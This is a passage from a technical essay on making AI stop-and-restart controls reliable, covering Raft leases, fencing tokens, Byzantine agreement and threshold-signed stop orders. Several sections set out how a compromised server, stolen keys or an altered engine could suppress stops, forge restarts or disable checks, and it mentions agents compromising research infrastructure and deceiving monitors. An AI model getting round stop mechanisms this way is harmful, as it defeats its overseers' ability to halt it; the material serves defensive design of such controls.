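| 14:40, network recovers | Receives a message from term 8, becomes a follower and overwrites its entry 212 | Carry on |

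Singapore's policy is lost, but no operator had received confirmation of it. An unconfirmed change can still succeed. If the Singapore server had copied its entry 212 to Dublin just before the cut, Dublin's log would have been more up to date than Virginia's, so Dublin would have won the election and could later have committed the entry. An operator's screen should therefore show "outcome unknown" when no confirmation arrives, and a second attempt should carry the same identifier as the first so that the servers recognise it and apply the change only once.

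Committed entries survive a change of leader because majorities overlap. A leader that commits a restart has stored it on more than half of the servers, and a later leader needs votes from more than half, so at least one server is in both groups. That server refuses any candidate whose log is behind its own. Ongaro and Ousterhout extend this argument to show that every later leader already has the restart in its log.

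An entry can still be overwritten after a majority of servers hold it. Suppose there are five servers, A to E. In term 2, A copies an entry to B and crashes. E wins term 3 with votes from C and D, writes a different entry in its own log, and crashes too. A returns, wins term 4 and copies its old entry to C. Three of the five servers now hold that entry. But if A crashes again, E can win the next election with votes from B, C and D, because its last entry has a later term than theirs. E can then overwrite A's entry with its own. To prevent this, a Raft leader uses the number of copies to commit only entries from its own term. When it commits one of these, all earlier entries in its log become final too. A control panel that showed a policy as in force because three servers held it would sometimes be wrong.

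Raft's correctness doesn't depend on clocks, but slow messages can leave the group without a steady leader. Ongaro and Ousterhout advise an election timeout about ten times as long as it takes to message every server and hear back. That exchange took 15 milliseconds on their test cluster, and they recommend timeouts of 150 to 300 milliseconds. A group that includes both Virginia and Singapore needs at least 155 milliseconds per exchange, so its timeout should be closer to two seconds. Each server also picks its timeout at random from a range, because servers that time out together split the vote. When the researchers gave all five servers the same timeout, elections took more than ten seconds. Adding five milliseconds of randomness reduced the median to 287 milliseconds.

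The servers must also agree on which servers can vote. Suppose a company expands its group from three servers to five, and the servers switch to the new list at different times. Two of the original three, still using the old list, could elect one leader while the third joined the two new servers to elect another with three votes out of five. Raft therefore uses an intermediate stage in which every decision needs a majority of the old list and a separate majority of the new one. New servers first copy the log without voting, so they don't delay decisions while they catch up.

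Raft is closely related to Paxos, the older algorithm behind Google's Chubby and Spanner. In the first phase of Paxos, a server gets a quorum to ignore older rounds and report anything they have already accepted. In the second, it asks a quorum to accept a value. Raft's elections correspond to the first phase, and its copying of log entries to the second. When Ongaro and Ousterhout taught both algorithms to 43 students, 33 scored higher on the questions about Raft. They were testing their own design, but 15 of the students had some experience with Paxos, which should have favoured the older algorithm. In practice, Chubby's builders reported such large gaps between the published algorithm and a working system that they expected to end up with an unproven protocol.

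### Stale reads and leader leases

Between 14:02:08 and 14:40, the Singapore server still acts as leader even though another server has replaced it. It can't commit anything, but if it answers read requests from its own copy, it can keep renewing permission for jobs that Virginia has stopped.

One system with this fault was etcd, a small Raft-based database where Kubernetes stores the state of its clusters. When Jepsen tested version 0.4.1 in 2014, any server in the leader state answered reads without checking for a newer leader. Later versions check by default. In a Jepsen tutorial on cljdoc, a test catches the problem when one process reads the value 3 after another has replaced it with 4.

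Raft's original remedy is a quorum read, in which the leader exchanges messages with a majority before it answers, to confirm that no later term has begun. Davis, Demirbas and Deng (2025), in *LeaseGuard*, consider this a large overhead to add to every read when elections are only occasional. Even so, half of the roughly 200,000 Raft groups in MongoDB's public cloud hold an election in any given week.

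A leader lease has less overhead. The group ensures that no other server can commit a change for a set time, during which the leader may answer from its own copy. The lease is the same kind of expiring permission described earlier, but the authority's own leader holds it. Some assumption about time seems unavoidable. Davis and colleagues cite a recent proof that if messages can take arbitrarily long, a linearizable store that survives even one crash cannot answer reads locally.

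Leases are also easy to get wrong. Davis and colleagues found that the published descriptions were vague and that several implementations had bugs. Two of these bugs, reported in HashiCorp's version of Raft in 2016 and in etcd's in 2024, were still open when they wrote. Even with a correct lease, the service that coordinates the TiDB database is unavailable for ten seconds after its leader fails, until the old lease ends. A leader whose disk has failed may also keep renewing its lease by heartbeat. In a stop system, that leader would keep renewing permissions but be unable to record stops.

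LeaseGuard removes the second danger by using the log as the lease. A leader may answer reads only while its newest committed entry is less than Δ seconds old, so a leader that can no longer commit entries must stop answering within Δ seconds. If there are no changes to record, the leader commits blank entries to renew the lease. A new leader already holds every entry that its predecessor committed, and it waits until all entries from earlier terms are more than Δ seconds old before it commits any of its own.

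During this wait, the new leader can store and copy incoming changes, then confirm them all when the wait is over. Its log may contain uncertain entries, which its predecessor may or may not have committed. The new leader can still answer reads that these entries don't affect, because the answer is the same whether or not the entries were committed. If the uncertain entries include a stop on job 88, the new leader does not answer reads about job 88 but can renew permission for all other jobs. In a test with three servers in one Amazon region, the new leader had 37 uncertain entries and answered 9,930 of 10,000 reads during a half-second wait.

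Those servers were a fraction of a millisecond apart, and the number of uncertain entries grows with distance and write rate. But control state changes so rarely that a global group would probably have only a few such entries. The clocks are the bigger risk. Answering reads during the wait requires clocks that correctly report their maximum error, and if they don't, an old leader may give stale answers. Amazon's clocks were within 50 microseconds in the test. The rest of the design needs only timers that drift by no more than a known amount.

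The lease also makes stopping a job take longer. If a stop order arrives at a newly elected leader, it can wait up to Δ for the old lease to end before the permission countdown begins. With Δ at one second and the 35-second bound from the earlier example, output may continue for slightly more than 36 seconds after the leader receives the order.

### Where to put the voters

The placement of the voting servers determines which failures a group survives. Suppose each site works 99.9 percent of the time, sites fail independently, and individual servers never fail on their own. With one voter at each of three sites, the group needs any two of them. If *p* is the availability of a site:

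> Probability of a reachable majority = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.999997 for *p* = 0.999

A majority is available 99.9997 percent of the time, which leaves about 95 seconds a year without one. The table compares this with three ways to place five voters, with the leader in Virginia.

| Voters | Site losses that leave a majority | Time without a majority per year | Network delay to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
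| 3 Virginia, 2 Dublin | Dublin | 8.8 hours | About 1 ms |
| 1 each in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore | Any one | 95 seconds | 55 ms |
| 2 Virginia, 2 Dublin, 1 Singapore | Any one | 95 seconds | 55 ms |
| 1 each in those three, Oregon and Frankfurt | Any two | 0.3 seconds | 55 ms |

The 3-2 split is no more available than a single site, because it has no majority without Virginia. The three Virginia servers can also commit a restart or a policy among themselves, so if a fire destroyed that site, Dublin might have no record of a change that the authority had confirmed. No split of voters over two sites avoids this dependence on one of them, so a third site is worth having even if it holds only one vote. The 2-2-1 split keeps a majority after losing any two servers, while a group with one voter at each of three sites can lose only one. But if one server is already out for maintenance, losing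 a site that still has two working voters leaves two of the five, which is not a majority.

The figure of 95 seconds is optimistic because sites also fail together. A bad software release can reach all of them within minutes, as OpenAI's monitoring service did in December 2024, and one wrong setting or expired certificate can disable every voter at once. If a shared fault takes down the whole group for one hour every year, that is almost 40 times the calculated 95 seconds. Adding sites doesn't reduce this downtime, so the 0.3 seconds in the last row has little practical meaning. The calculation also counts a site as working if its machines are up, even if a network fault keeps it from reaching the other sites.

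Sites can also depend on each other in ways that nobody has written down. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, ran a high-availability cluster across three data centres in Oregon. In November 2023 the largest of them, with more than a third of the machines, lost power. According to The Stack's *40-hour Cloudflare outage*, software dependencies that Cloudflare hadn't known about prevented the planned switch to the other two from finishing, and the company had never tested losing that site.

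The delays in the table come from distance. A leader commits as soon as enough followers have replied, so slower ones don't matter. Over direct optical fibre, a round trip from Virginia takes at least 35 milliseconds to Oregon, 55 to Dublin, 65 to Frankfurt and 155 to Singapore. With five sites, the leader in Virginia needs two replies and has them after 55 milliseconds. Writing to disk adds a little at each server. An operator at another site must also reach the leader and hear back. With one voter in each of the three original sites, and 112 milliseconds between Dublin and Singapore, the minimum times from request to confirmation are:

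| Leader | Operator in Virginia | Operator in Dublin | Operator in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 55 ms | 110 ms | 210 ms |
| Dublin | 110 ms | 55 ms | 167 ms |
| Singapore | 267 ms | 224 ms | 112 ms |

Even a 267-millisecond delay hardly matters for a change that people make once a week, so speed is no reason to keep restarts and policy changes out of a global group. Delay matters more for permission renewals, which engines send constantly. The company can make the Singapore server unlikely to become leader by giving it a longer election timeout than the others.

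### One group or many

The simplest arrangement is one consensus group for the whole company. The group keeps every restart, policy change and change of operators in a single ordered list, but a site cut off from the majority of the group can't make any of these changes.

If each region had its own consensus group, Singapore could keep restarting its own jobs during a partition. But three groups would each have to lift a stop on account 311, and they might reach different decisions. A company-wide policy would also no longer take effect at a single moment. A sensible division is for regional groups to decide about jobs that run only in their region, and for the global group to decide about policies, operators and whole accounts.

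A designer can also change how many servers must agree. Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman (2016), in *Flexible Paxos*, observed that Paxos doesn't need majorities. It only needs every quorum that elects a leader to share a server with every quorum that commits a change. If *E* servers must agree to elect a leader and *C* to commit, out of *N*:

> *E* + *C* > *N*

With five servers, a leader could commit with two if elections needed four. In the five-site group, commits would then take 35 milliseconds instead of 55, because Oregon's reply would be enough. But if the leader's site and one other went down together, the three remaining servers couldn't elect a replacement. Saving 20 milliseconds on a weekly policy change isn't worth that risk. The rule is more useful for groups with an even number of servers. In a group of four, a majority is three, but two servers are enough to commit as long as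 elections still need three.

The opposite extreme, requiring every server to store a policy before it takes effect, is more interesting for safety controls because it gives a cut-off site a guarantee that no newer policy has taken effect without it. But it also lets one unreachable site block every policy change, including an urgent ban. Plain Raft can't pair this rule with elections that need less than a majority, since two candidates could win the same term. Paxos avoids this problem by giving each server its own round numbers. *Relaxed Paxos* (Howard and Mortier, 2022) weakens the overlap rule further. If a server learns during the first phase that somebody proposed a value in an earlier round, its quorum no longer has to overlap with the committing quorums of that round or any before it.

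Google's Spanner spreads its data over many Paxos groups and uses clocks to put changes in different groups into one order. Its clock service, TrueTime, returns an interval guaranteed to contain the true time, and machines with GPS receivers or atomic clocks in each data centre keep that interval short. Davis and colleagues give its average error as 4 milliseconds in 2012. Before Spanner confirms a change, it waits until the change's timestamp is certainly in the past, so a later change always gets a later timestamp, even in another group. A company with regional groups could use such timestamps to work out which policy was in force when a job restarted, but with one global group it could read this from the group's log. Spanner's clocks would be worth adding only if the control state were too large for a single group.

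Amazon went furthest in dividing up its groups. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes Physalia, which holds settings for the virtual disks that Amazon's cloud customers rent. The Paper Trail's *Availability in AWS' Physalia* explains that Amazon keeps each disk's data on a chain of servers and needs a reliable record of which servers form the chain. Because of the limits set by the CAP theorem, the designers wanted millions of small databases instead of one. According to *Distributed Systems Review*, each database runs Paxos on seven servers, so it keeps working if three fail.

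Amazon also places each of Physalia's small databases so that it will probably be on the same side of a network partition as the machine that uses it (Willison, 2020). This placement is the basis for the claim that Physalia offers consistency and high availability even during partitions. CAP still applies to a client that is cut off from its database, but this happens to few clients.

An AI company could likewise keep a job's restart record at the site where the job runs, so that local staff could restart it during a partition. But the company should not issue the job's expiring run permission from that site, because the engine could then keep renewing it throughout the partition. Placement that suits an ordinary database can therefore defeat the purpose of an expiring permission. An account with agents at all three sites has no single best location.

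### Two network faults

GitHub's 2018 outage shows why a vote on who leads is not enough. On 21 October, work on faulty optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's East Coast hub and its main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. InfoQ (2018) explains that the data centre went on accepting writes that never reached the West Coast. Orchestrator, the program that managed GitHub's databases, detected the partition and sent all new writes to the West Coast. Each side then had changes that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't simply switch back.

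GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reports 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service, about 2,000 times as long as the network cut that caused it. GitHub ultimately lost no user data, but nine days later its staff were still manually reconciling a few seconds of writes.

Orchestrator chose a new main database quickly, but the old one had already confirmed writes that had not been copied to the other coast. A Raft leader that lost its majority could not have confirmed them. If these writes had been restart orders, an operator in the east might have seen a restart order succeed and then disappear when the west took over. A buyer told that a control system "uses consensus" should ask whether its servers vote on each order or only on which server stores the orders.

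*A Byzantine failure in the real world* (Lianza and Snook, 2020) describes Cloudflare's outage of 2 November 2020, which began when a network switch partially failed and caused errors in etcd. Automatic systems promoted new primary databases, the databases that handled logins became overloaded, and customers had trouble with Cloudflare's dashboard and API for six hours and 33 minutes. Cloudflare had spare equipment at every level, including two switches per rack, but had not foreseen this combination of partly working parts. It later reconsidered the settings of its automatic repairs.

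A partial partition can unsettle a Raft group even if every server follows the rules. Suppose Virginia leads, Dublin can reach both other sites, and Singapore can't reach Virginia:

1. Singapore receives no heartbeats, starts a new term and asks Dublin for its vote.
2. Dublin adopts the higher term and votes for Singapore. When Virginia next contacts Dublin, it learns of the new term and steps down.
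3. Now Virginia receives no heartbeats, so it starts another term and takes the leadership back in the same way.

Leadership can keep switching like this for as long as the fault lasts, and nobody can reliably commit a restart or a policy. Ongaro and Ousterhout propose a rule that helps, though they designed it for servers that keep calling elections after the group has removed them. Under this rule, a server ignores vote requests if it has heard from a leader within the minimum election timeout. Dublin would then ignore Singapore's requests, and Virginia would remain leader. An operator should check whether the chosen version of Raft includes this rule.

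The word "Byzantine" in the title refers to faults in which different observers see different things. Lost messages alone can produce the loop above. Raft is designed to stay correct when messages are lost, though it may become unavailable. It does not protect against servers that send false messages.

### Orders from a leader that has lost its post

Even if the group's log is in perfect order, old messages can still do damage outside it. Jepsen found this problem when it tested etcd 3.4.3, the latest version in October 2019. The tests ran on clusters of five servers, and Jepsen cut the network in several patterns, crashed and paused servers, and set clocks wrong by up to hundreds of seconds. Reading and writing stored values worked correctly throughout, but locks did not.

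A lock is supposed to let only one program at a time use a resource. In etcd, each lock depends on a lease, so that a crashed program can't hold the lock forever. Jepsen had five processes use a lock to take turns updating a set of numbers. Each read the set, waited about a second, and wrote it back with one number added. With two-second leases and a process pause every five seconds, about 18 percent of the acknowledged updates were lost. Locks with leases of one to three seconds generally failed within minutes, even on healthy clusters.

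Pauses explain most of this. A process takes the lock and stops running for a few seconds, perhaps because its computer is busy. The lease expires and a second process takes the lock. Then the first process resumes as if it still held the lock and overwrites the second one's work. In its reply, the etcd team agreed that its documentation had given unsafe examples.

An inference engine can fail in the same way. The bound on stop times assumes that a generation takes at most *G* seconds after the engine checks its permission. If the machine freezes just after the check, the next token may come out a minute late. That delay is probably harmless for a single token but might not be for a payment.

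The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time the right to act passes to someone else. For example:

1. The scheduler starts a payment agent and gives it token 33.
2. The agent's machine freezes, and its permission expires.
3. The scheduler starts a replacement with token 34. The replacement makes the payment, and the payment database records 34 as the highest token it has seen.
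4. The first machine wakes up and sends its own payment with token 33. The database refuses it, because 33 is lower than 34.

As a worked example on pkg.go.dev shows, the database must check the token because the frozen agent can't detect that it is late. Jepsen suggests using etcd's revision number as the token, since it only increases. The token doesn't undo what the first agent did before it froze, so if that agent had moved half of a sum, its replacement would have to detect this and deal with it. Tokens give no protection for payments sent directly to an outside bank that doesn't check them, although the company could send all payments through its own program that checks them.

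Raft's term numbers can serve as fencing tokens for orders to the engines. Each order carries its leader's term. An engine records the highest term it has seen and rejects restarts, policies and renewals from a lower one. Suppose the leader of term 7, in Singapore, sent version 57 of the policy to an engine in Dublin, but the network delayed it. By the time it arrives, the engine has version 58 from the leader of term 8, so it rejects version 57. No committed order is lost, because the new leader's log includes every order that the old leader committed.

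Stop orders should be exempt from the term check. A stop from term 7 may have come from a site that hasn't yet received notice of term 8, and the engine should still obey it. The check also can't protect an engine that is in contact only with the old leader, because that engine has never received a higher term number. Its renewals won't stop until the old leader's lease runs out.

### Models and drills

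It's hard to foresee every order in which messages, crashes and elections can occur. Model checking, which Sharma used on expiring policies, searches these orders automatically. If some sequence of events in the model leads to two leaders in one term, the checking program prints that sequence.

The method can reveal new designs as well as faults. Davis and colleagues say they discovered both of LeaseGuard's improvements while exploring their TLA+ model. But their first model missed a serious bug that let a new leader answer queries affected by the uncertain part of its log. The checker missed it because the model treated long stretches of work as single, indivisible steps, while real servers can be interrupted partway through. Proofs have similar limits. Ongaro and Ousterhout wrote a 400-line specification of Raft and had a computer check a proof that committed entries survive, but the proof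 relies on some assumptions that the computer did not check.

A model also can't show whether programmers followed it, so the running software needs its own tests. Jepsen records every request and answer while it injects faults, then looks for an order of events that would make all the answers correct. If no such order exists, it has found a bug, but a run that passes doesn't rule out a failure in the next one. By Jepsen's own account, its tests can prove the presence of bugs but not their absence. Its etcd tests also didn't cover corrupted disks or servers that misbehave arbitrarily.

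Drills go further, because they include the company's own network, settings and staff. A useful one for a stop system would cut off the leader's site without warning. The testers would submit a stop on the majority side and conflicting restarts on both sides, then reconnect the site and check the results:

- At most one of the restarts took effect, and no operator saw a confirmation for the other.
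- The old leader stopped renewing permissions when its lease ran out.
- The last token from the stopped job came out within the calculated bound.
- After the site reconnected, engines refused any restart or policy that the old leader had sent late.

The testers would need synchronised clocks and should allow for clock error when comparing times from different sites. They should repeat the drill with a 43-second cut, with traffic failing in one direction, and with only one pair of sites unable to communicate. Switching off a whole site is the drill most likely to find hidden dependencies like Cloudflare's. It's also the most likely to cause an outage, so the company should first try it on a research cluster where halting every job does little harm.

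## Orders that survive compromised control servers

A Raft group survives servers that crash or lose contact, but only if every server follows the protocol. Castro and Liskov (1999) note in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that Paxos also tolerates only benign faults. In July 2026, AI agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which is a reason to plan for a control server that no longer follows the protocol.

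Suppose an attacker controls the Virginia server while it leads the group. The attacker can suppress a stop by confirming order 4127 to the operator, never copying it to Dublin or Singapore, and continuing to renew job 88's permission. The attacker can also forge a restart order. Raft's followers check only that a new entry fits their logs, so they store the forged order and it commits.

A compromised follower can also do damage. If Dublin breaks the rule of one vote per term and votes for both Virginia and Singapore, each has two votes out of three, and the two majorities overlap only in the compromised server. Dublin can then help Virginia commit a policy that bans agents from running code and help Singapore commit one that allows it.

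### Agreement by PBFT

A server has a Byzantine fault when it behaves arbitrarily, for example by sending conflicting messages to different servers. Castro and Liskov's algorithm, PBFT, keeps the non-faulty servers in agreement while up to *f* of the *n* servers have such faults. Liskov recounts in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* how PBFT grew out of Viewstamped Replication, a 1980s protocol that survives crashes.

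PBFT needs at least 3*f* + 1 servers, for the following reason:

1. The *f* faulty servers may never answer, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f*.
2. The servers that stay silent may be honest ones with a slow connection. In that case, *f* of the answers come from faulty servers and only *n* − 2*f* from honest ones.
3. The honest answers must outnumber the false ones, so *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

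Tolerating *f* compromised servers takes 3*f* + 1 servers in total, so tolerating one takes four and tolerating two takes seven. A quorum is 2*f* + 1 servers. Any two quorums share at least 2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 servers, so at least one honest server is in both, and it will not support two conflicting orders.

Here is how a restart passes through a group of four, with a server in Oregon added to the original three sites and *f* = 1:

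1. The operator signs the restart and sends it to the leader.
2. In the pre-prepare round, the leader gives the restart a number, say 301, and proposes it to the other servers.
3. In the prepare round, each of the others checks the signatures and makes sure that it hasn't accepted a different order as 301. It then announces its acceptance to every server. Once a server has the proposal and two matching announcements (2*f*, possibly including its own), no other order can become number 301 under this leader.
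4. In the commit round, each server that has reached this point announces it. A server that holds three such announcements (2*f* + 1, including its own) carries out the restart.
5. The servers reply to the operator, who accepts the result after two matching replies (*f* + 1), because at most one of them can be false.

The leader can't fake a restart order because it can't forge the operator's signature. If it ignores an order, the operator sends the order to all the servers, and they replace the leader if the order isn't carried out in time. The commit round ensures that a completed order survives this change. A new leader has to present messages from 2*f* + 1 servers, and at least one honest server among them has a record of the order.

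PBFT does not check whether an order is wise. If somebody steals an operator's key and signs a restart order with it, the honest servers will agree on that order.

If a network fault separates Virginia and Oregon from Dublin and Singapore, each side has two servers. A quorum is three, so neither side can commit anything. Permission renewals fail as well, because an engine can't trust a single server's approval and PBFT requires 2*f* + 1 matching replies to a read. If the engines fail closed, all four sites halt when their permissions lapse. A group of seven servers has a quorum of five, so a 4-3 split still stops both sides, while a Raft group of seven would continue with four. If a compromised server in a group of four stays silent, losing contact with one more server also halts everything.

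The formula also depends on servers failing independently. Castro and Liskov recommend giving each server a different implementation of the software, a different operating system, and its own administrator and root password. If all four servers run the same program, an attacker who uses a flaw to take over one can probably take over the rest. Writing the program several times is only a partial remedy. A blog post on the paper, also called *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), points out that developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

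### What the extra rounds cost

In PBFT, every server sends messages to every other, which takes 2*n*(*n* − 1) messages per order with *n* servers. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) has the servers send their votes to the leader instead. The leader combines the votes into one signature and sends it out. This adds a round but needs only about 7(*n* − 1) messages. With 100 servers, the total falls from 19,800 to 693. With four, it falls only from 24 to 21, so a small control group saves very few messages.

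HotStuff's simpler way of replacing a leader may be more useful. A new leader in PBFT has to pass on evidence from 2*f* + 1 servers, while in HotStuff it passes on only the most recent certificate it has received. BFT-SMaRt, an established system of the PBFT type, got stuck when Yin and colleagues forced it to change leaders frequently. Their speed tests are weak evidence about servers spread around the world, because the machines were less than a millisecond apart or had an artificial delay of 5 or 10 milliseconds.

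In *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026) ran BFT-SMaRt in a simulated worldwide network of 16 Amazon regions. Each region had a server and a client, and the network delays came from a year of real measurements.

| Operation | Servers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement as measured at the leader, *f* = 3 | 10 of 16 | 232 ms |
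| Change requested by a client in Europe, *f* = 2 | 10 of 16 | 365 ms |
| The same, with votes only from seven well-connected servers | 5 of 7 | 187 ms |
| Read by a client in Asia-Pacific, *f* = 3 | 10 of 16 | 174 ms |

They also tested a protocol that removes one of the three rounds but needs 13 servers instead of ten. It cut agreement time at the leader by only 24 percent, and clients in some regions waited longer than before.

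These delays are short enough for policy changes and permission renewals. PBFT's bigger drawbacks are that it needs more servers, with separate administrators and software, and that a partition is more likely to halt everything.

*Tolerating Disasters with Hierarchical Consensus* (2025) reduces that last risk by putting a Byzantine group inside each site and requiring only a majority of the sites to agree. A site's message counts only if 2*f* + 1 of its servers have signed it. Three sites with four servers each can lose one whole site and still tolerate one compromised server in each of the other two. But the design assumes that a site either crashes or has at most *f* compromised servers. An attacker with the Virginia administrator's password might control all four servers there, which would violate that assumption.

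### Signed orders that engines check

A company can issue stop orders without having to trust its control servers. It gives a private signing key to each of several holders, who may be people, departments or outside bodies, and stores the matching public keys in every engine. An engine obeys an order only if enough holders have signed it. The control servers just deliver orders, so a compromised server can drop an order but can't forge one. If a server drops an order, the holders can send it by another route.

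Stop orders need this protection as much as restarts do. Perez warns that a system which obeys anyone who plausibly asks "can be commandeered as easily as halted".

Suppose *f* holders are compromised and may sign anything or refuse to sign, and another *c* are out of contact. The number of signatures for a stop, *s*, must satisfy:

> *f* < *s* ≤ *n* − *f* − *c*

The lower bound on *s* keeps compromised holders from ordering a stop by themselves, and the upper bound lets the honest holders still in contact order one without help. With *n* = 7, *f* = 2 and *c* = 2, *s* must be more than 2 and at most 3, so it is 3. Such an *s* exists only if *n* is at least 2*f* + *c* + 1, so seven is the smallest number of holders that works for these values of *f* and *c*.

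PBFT would need five of seven servers to agree on each order, because it has to put orders into one sequence. Stop orders never conflict with each other, so the groups of servers that sign them don't have to overlap.

The holders can sign separately or use a threshold signature, in which any *s* partial signatures combine into one that a single public key verifies. HotStuff compresses its votes this way. Separate signatures seem better for stop orders because they show who signed and are still small. Three of them take up 192 bytes in Ed25519, a common signature scheme.

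Getting three people to sign at night may take a long time. The company could give some of the keys to automatic monitors, but *f* would then have to include monitors that an agent might deceive or take over.

### Five signatures for a restart

Restarts can require more signatures than stops, because an unwanted restart may release a dangerous agent. With seven holders, two of them compromised, the choice looks like this:

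| Signatures required | Honest signers, at least | Holders who can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

If a restart needed three signatures, two compromised holders and one honest holder who made a mistake could approve it. Requiring five signatures means at least three honest holders must agree.

Requiring five signatures also helps prevent conflicting restarts, such as one that starts a payment agent in Virginia and another that starts it in Singapore. Any two groups of five share at least three holders, and at least one of those three is honest. If honest holders never sign two conflicting restarts, only one can succeed.

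But neither order might get the five signatures it needs. Suppose three honest holders sign for Virginia and two for Singapore, while the compromised holders refuse to sign. If one of the three gives up on Virginia and signs for Singapore as well, the compromised holders can then sign both orders, and both reach five. PBFT's rules for changing leaders resolve such ties safely, which signatures alone can't do.

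Even five signers may not have seen every stop, so a restart must still name the stops it lifts. For example, among seven holders, A to G, holders A, B and C could sign stop 18 on account 311 while C, D, E, F and G sign a restart. If D, E, F and G have seen only stop 17, they depend on C, the only holder in both groups, who may be compromised and withhold stop 18 from them.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built a system of this kind for resuming halted agents. The halted system assembles evidence about its state, a person adds a decision and the reasons for it, and the signature covers both parts. In a version that required two signers, all 2,000 attempts with one captured key failed. This is a useful check of the software, but any verifier that correctly requires two signatures should reject these attempts. The basic protocol does not cover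 stolen keys or malicious signers.

Honest signers can also be misled about what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after altering the web page where staff approved transfers. Several people signed a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. A holder's signing device should therefore display the order itself rather than depend on a control server to describe it.

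### Sabotage and long outages

Making stops easy and restarts hard reduces one danger but increases another. The table shows what happens if the attacker gets more keys than the company planned for. It compares this design with one that requires four signatures for any order, and assumes that all seven key holders are in contact.

| Keys the attacker holds | 3 to stop, 5 to restart | 4 for either |
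|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attacker can do nothing alone | Attacker can do nothing alone |
| 3 | Attacker can stop anything, and the other four can't restart it | Attacker can do nothing alone |
| 4 | Attacker can stop but not restart; the other three can still stop | Attacker can stop and restart; the others can do neither |
| 5 | Attacker can stop and restart; the others can do neither | The same |

With the 3-and-5 rule, an attacker needs five keys to release a stopped agent but only three to cause an outage that nobody can end. That may be acceptable for frontier research but not for a hospital. The 4-and-4 rule resists sabotage better but fails in the earlier example, where two holders are compromised and two are out of contact, because the remaining three can't order a stop.

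The number of signatures required could depend on how much an order would halt. One signature might be enough to stop a single job, where sabotage does little harm, while stopping a model everywhere would take three. A compromised key holder could still stop jobs one at a time, so the company would need to limit how many jobs each holder can stop in an hour.

Another option is to let a three-signature stop lapse after a day unless five holders confirm it. That would end an outage caused by sabotage, but an attacker who kept the holders out of contact for a day could restart a dangerous job.

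### Lost keys and old orders

Losing keys blocks restarts before it blocks stops. If three of the seven holders lose their keys, the other four can still order stops but can't lift any. If changing the list of holders takes five signatures, they can't replace the missing keys either. When two compromised holders refuse to sign, losing one key has the same effect. The company should therefore replace a key as soon as one is lost.

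*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) considers the same problem for chips that need signed licences to run. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen. To guard against theft, the paper also recommends shared control of the keys.

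After a stolen key is replaced, an engine will still accept orders signed with it until the engine receives the new list of keys. A site that has lost contact will therefore keep accepting those orders. All engines should also apply changes to the list in the same order, so a consensus group should manage them.

An attacker may also keep a genuine order and send it again later. Most such replays are harmless if each restart names the stop it lifts, because a second copy of the order lifting stop 17 cannot lift stop 18. A restart that never arrived is a bigger problem. If the holders sign one, see no effect and decide to leave the job stopped, anyone who kept the signed order can still deliver it a month later. To prevent this, the holders need to issue a new stop, which the old restart cannot lift.

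Fernandez's verifier rejects any order that is too old or whose identifier it has already accepted. The age limit would be a mistake for stop orders, because a stop order delayed for a week by a network partition should still take effect. Permissions to run do need a freshness check, such as a new number from the engine. Petrie's chips use a random 128-bit number.

### When somebody disables the check

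Requiring more signatures does not help if an attacker controls the machine and can change the engine. The attacker can then delete the code that checks orders or replace the seven public keys with their own. Barnett and colleagues warn that software restrictions on AI computing may be easier to subvert than other methods. Perez recommends that the mechanisms for authenticating and carrying out a stop operate independently of the agent.

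The safety check can run on a separate processor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

Petrie goes further and proposes building thousands of small checking circuits into each AI chip, with every circuit controlling an operation the chip needs. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5 percent of an NVIDIA H100. The public keys would be part of the circuit, which would prevent an attacker from swapping them but also prevent the owner from replacing them if the matching private keys were stolen. Petrie's paper presents a design but reports no test on a manufactured chip.

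### When rivals share control

Full Byzantine agreement is probably not worthwhile for a company that runs all its own control servers. Surviving two faulty servers takes seven machines instead of Raft's five, and the extra machines add little protection if the same administrators can log in to all seven. Signed orders delivered through an ordinary Raft group prevent the worst outcome, a forged restart order. A compromised leader could still withhold orders or show different logs to different readers, so engines should also accept signed stop orders from any other source.

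University of Utah lecture slides, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, similarly explain that few organisations use such protocols because most systems don't span trust domains. The case for using them is much stronger in systems that do. If rival companies or states agreed to share control over when certain models may run, none would want a competitor's server to lead a Raft group. They would also need one agreed sequence of policies, restarts and changes to the list of key holders, which separate signatures can't provide. They would already have separate administrators, as PBFT requires.

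Barnett and colleagues discuss halts that governments would coordinate. If seven states each ran one server and held one key, with the thresholds above, any three could halt the models everywhere or block a restart. If the states split into blocs of four and three that cut their links, neither bloc would have the five servers needed to change a policy or renew a permission, so every data centre under the agreement would halt. States might reject that risk and insist on renewing permissions for their own data centres, but then each could keep its models running after the others had voted to stop them.

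## Safety policies and shared usage limits

An engine that has permission to run a job must still apply the company's safety policy, which contains at least four kinds of rule. (The classifier in the first row is a smaller model that scores each request for danger.)

| Kind of rule | Example | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier threshold | Refuse requests that score 0.8 or more | Refuse requests that score 0.7 or more |
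| Blocked accounts | Account 290 | Accounts 290 and 311 |
| Tool permissions | Agents may run code and send email | Agents may run code |
| Model access list | 40 organisations may use the newest model | 12 organisations may use it |

Engines read these rules far more often than operators change them, so the usual design makes reading fast at the expense of writing:

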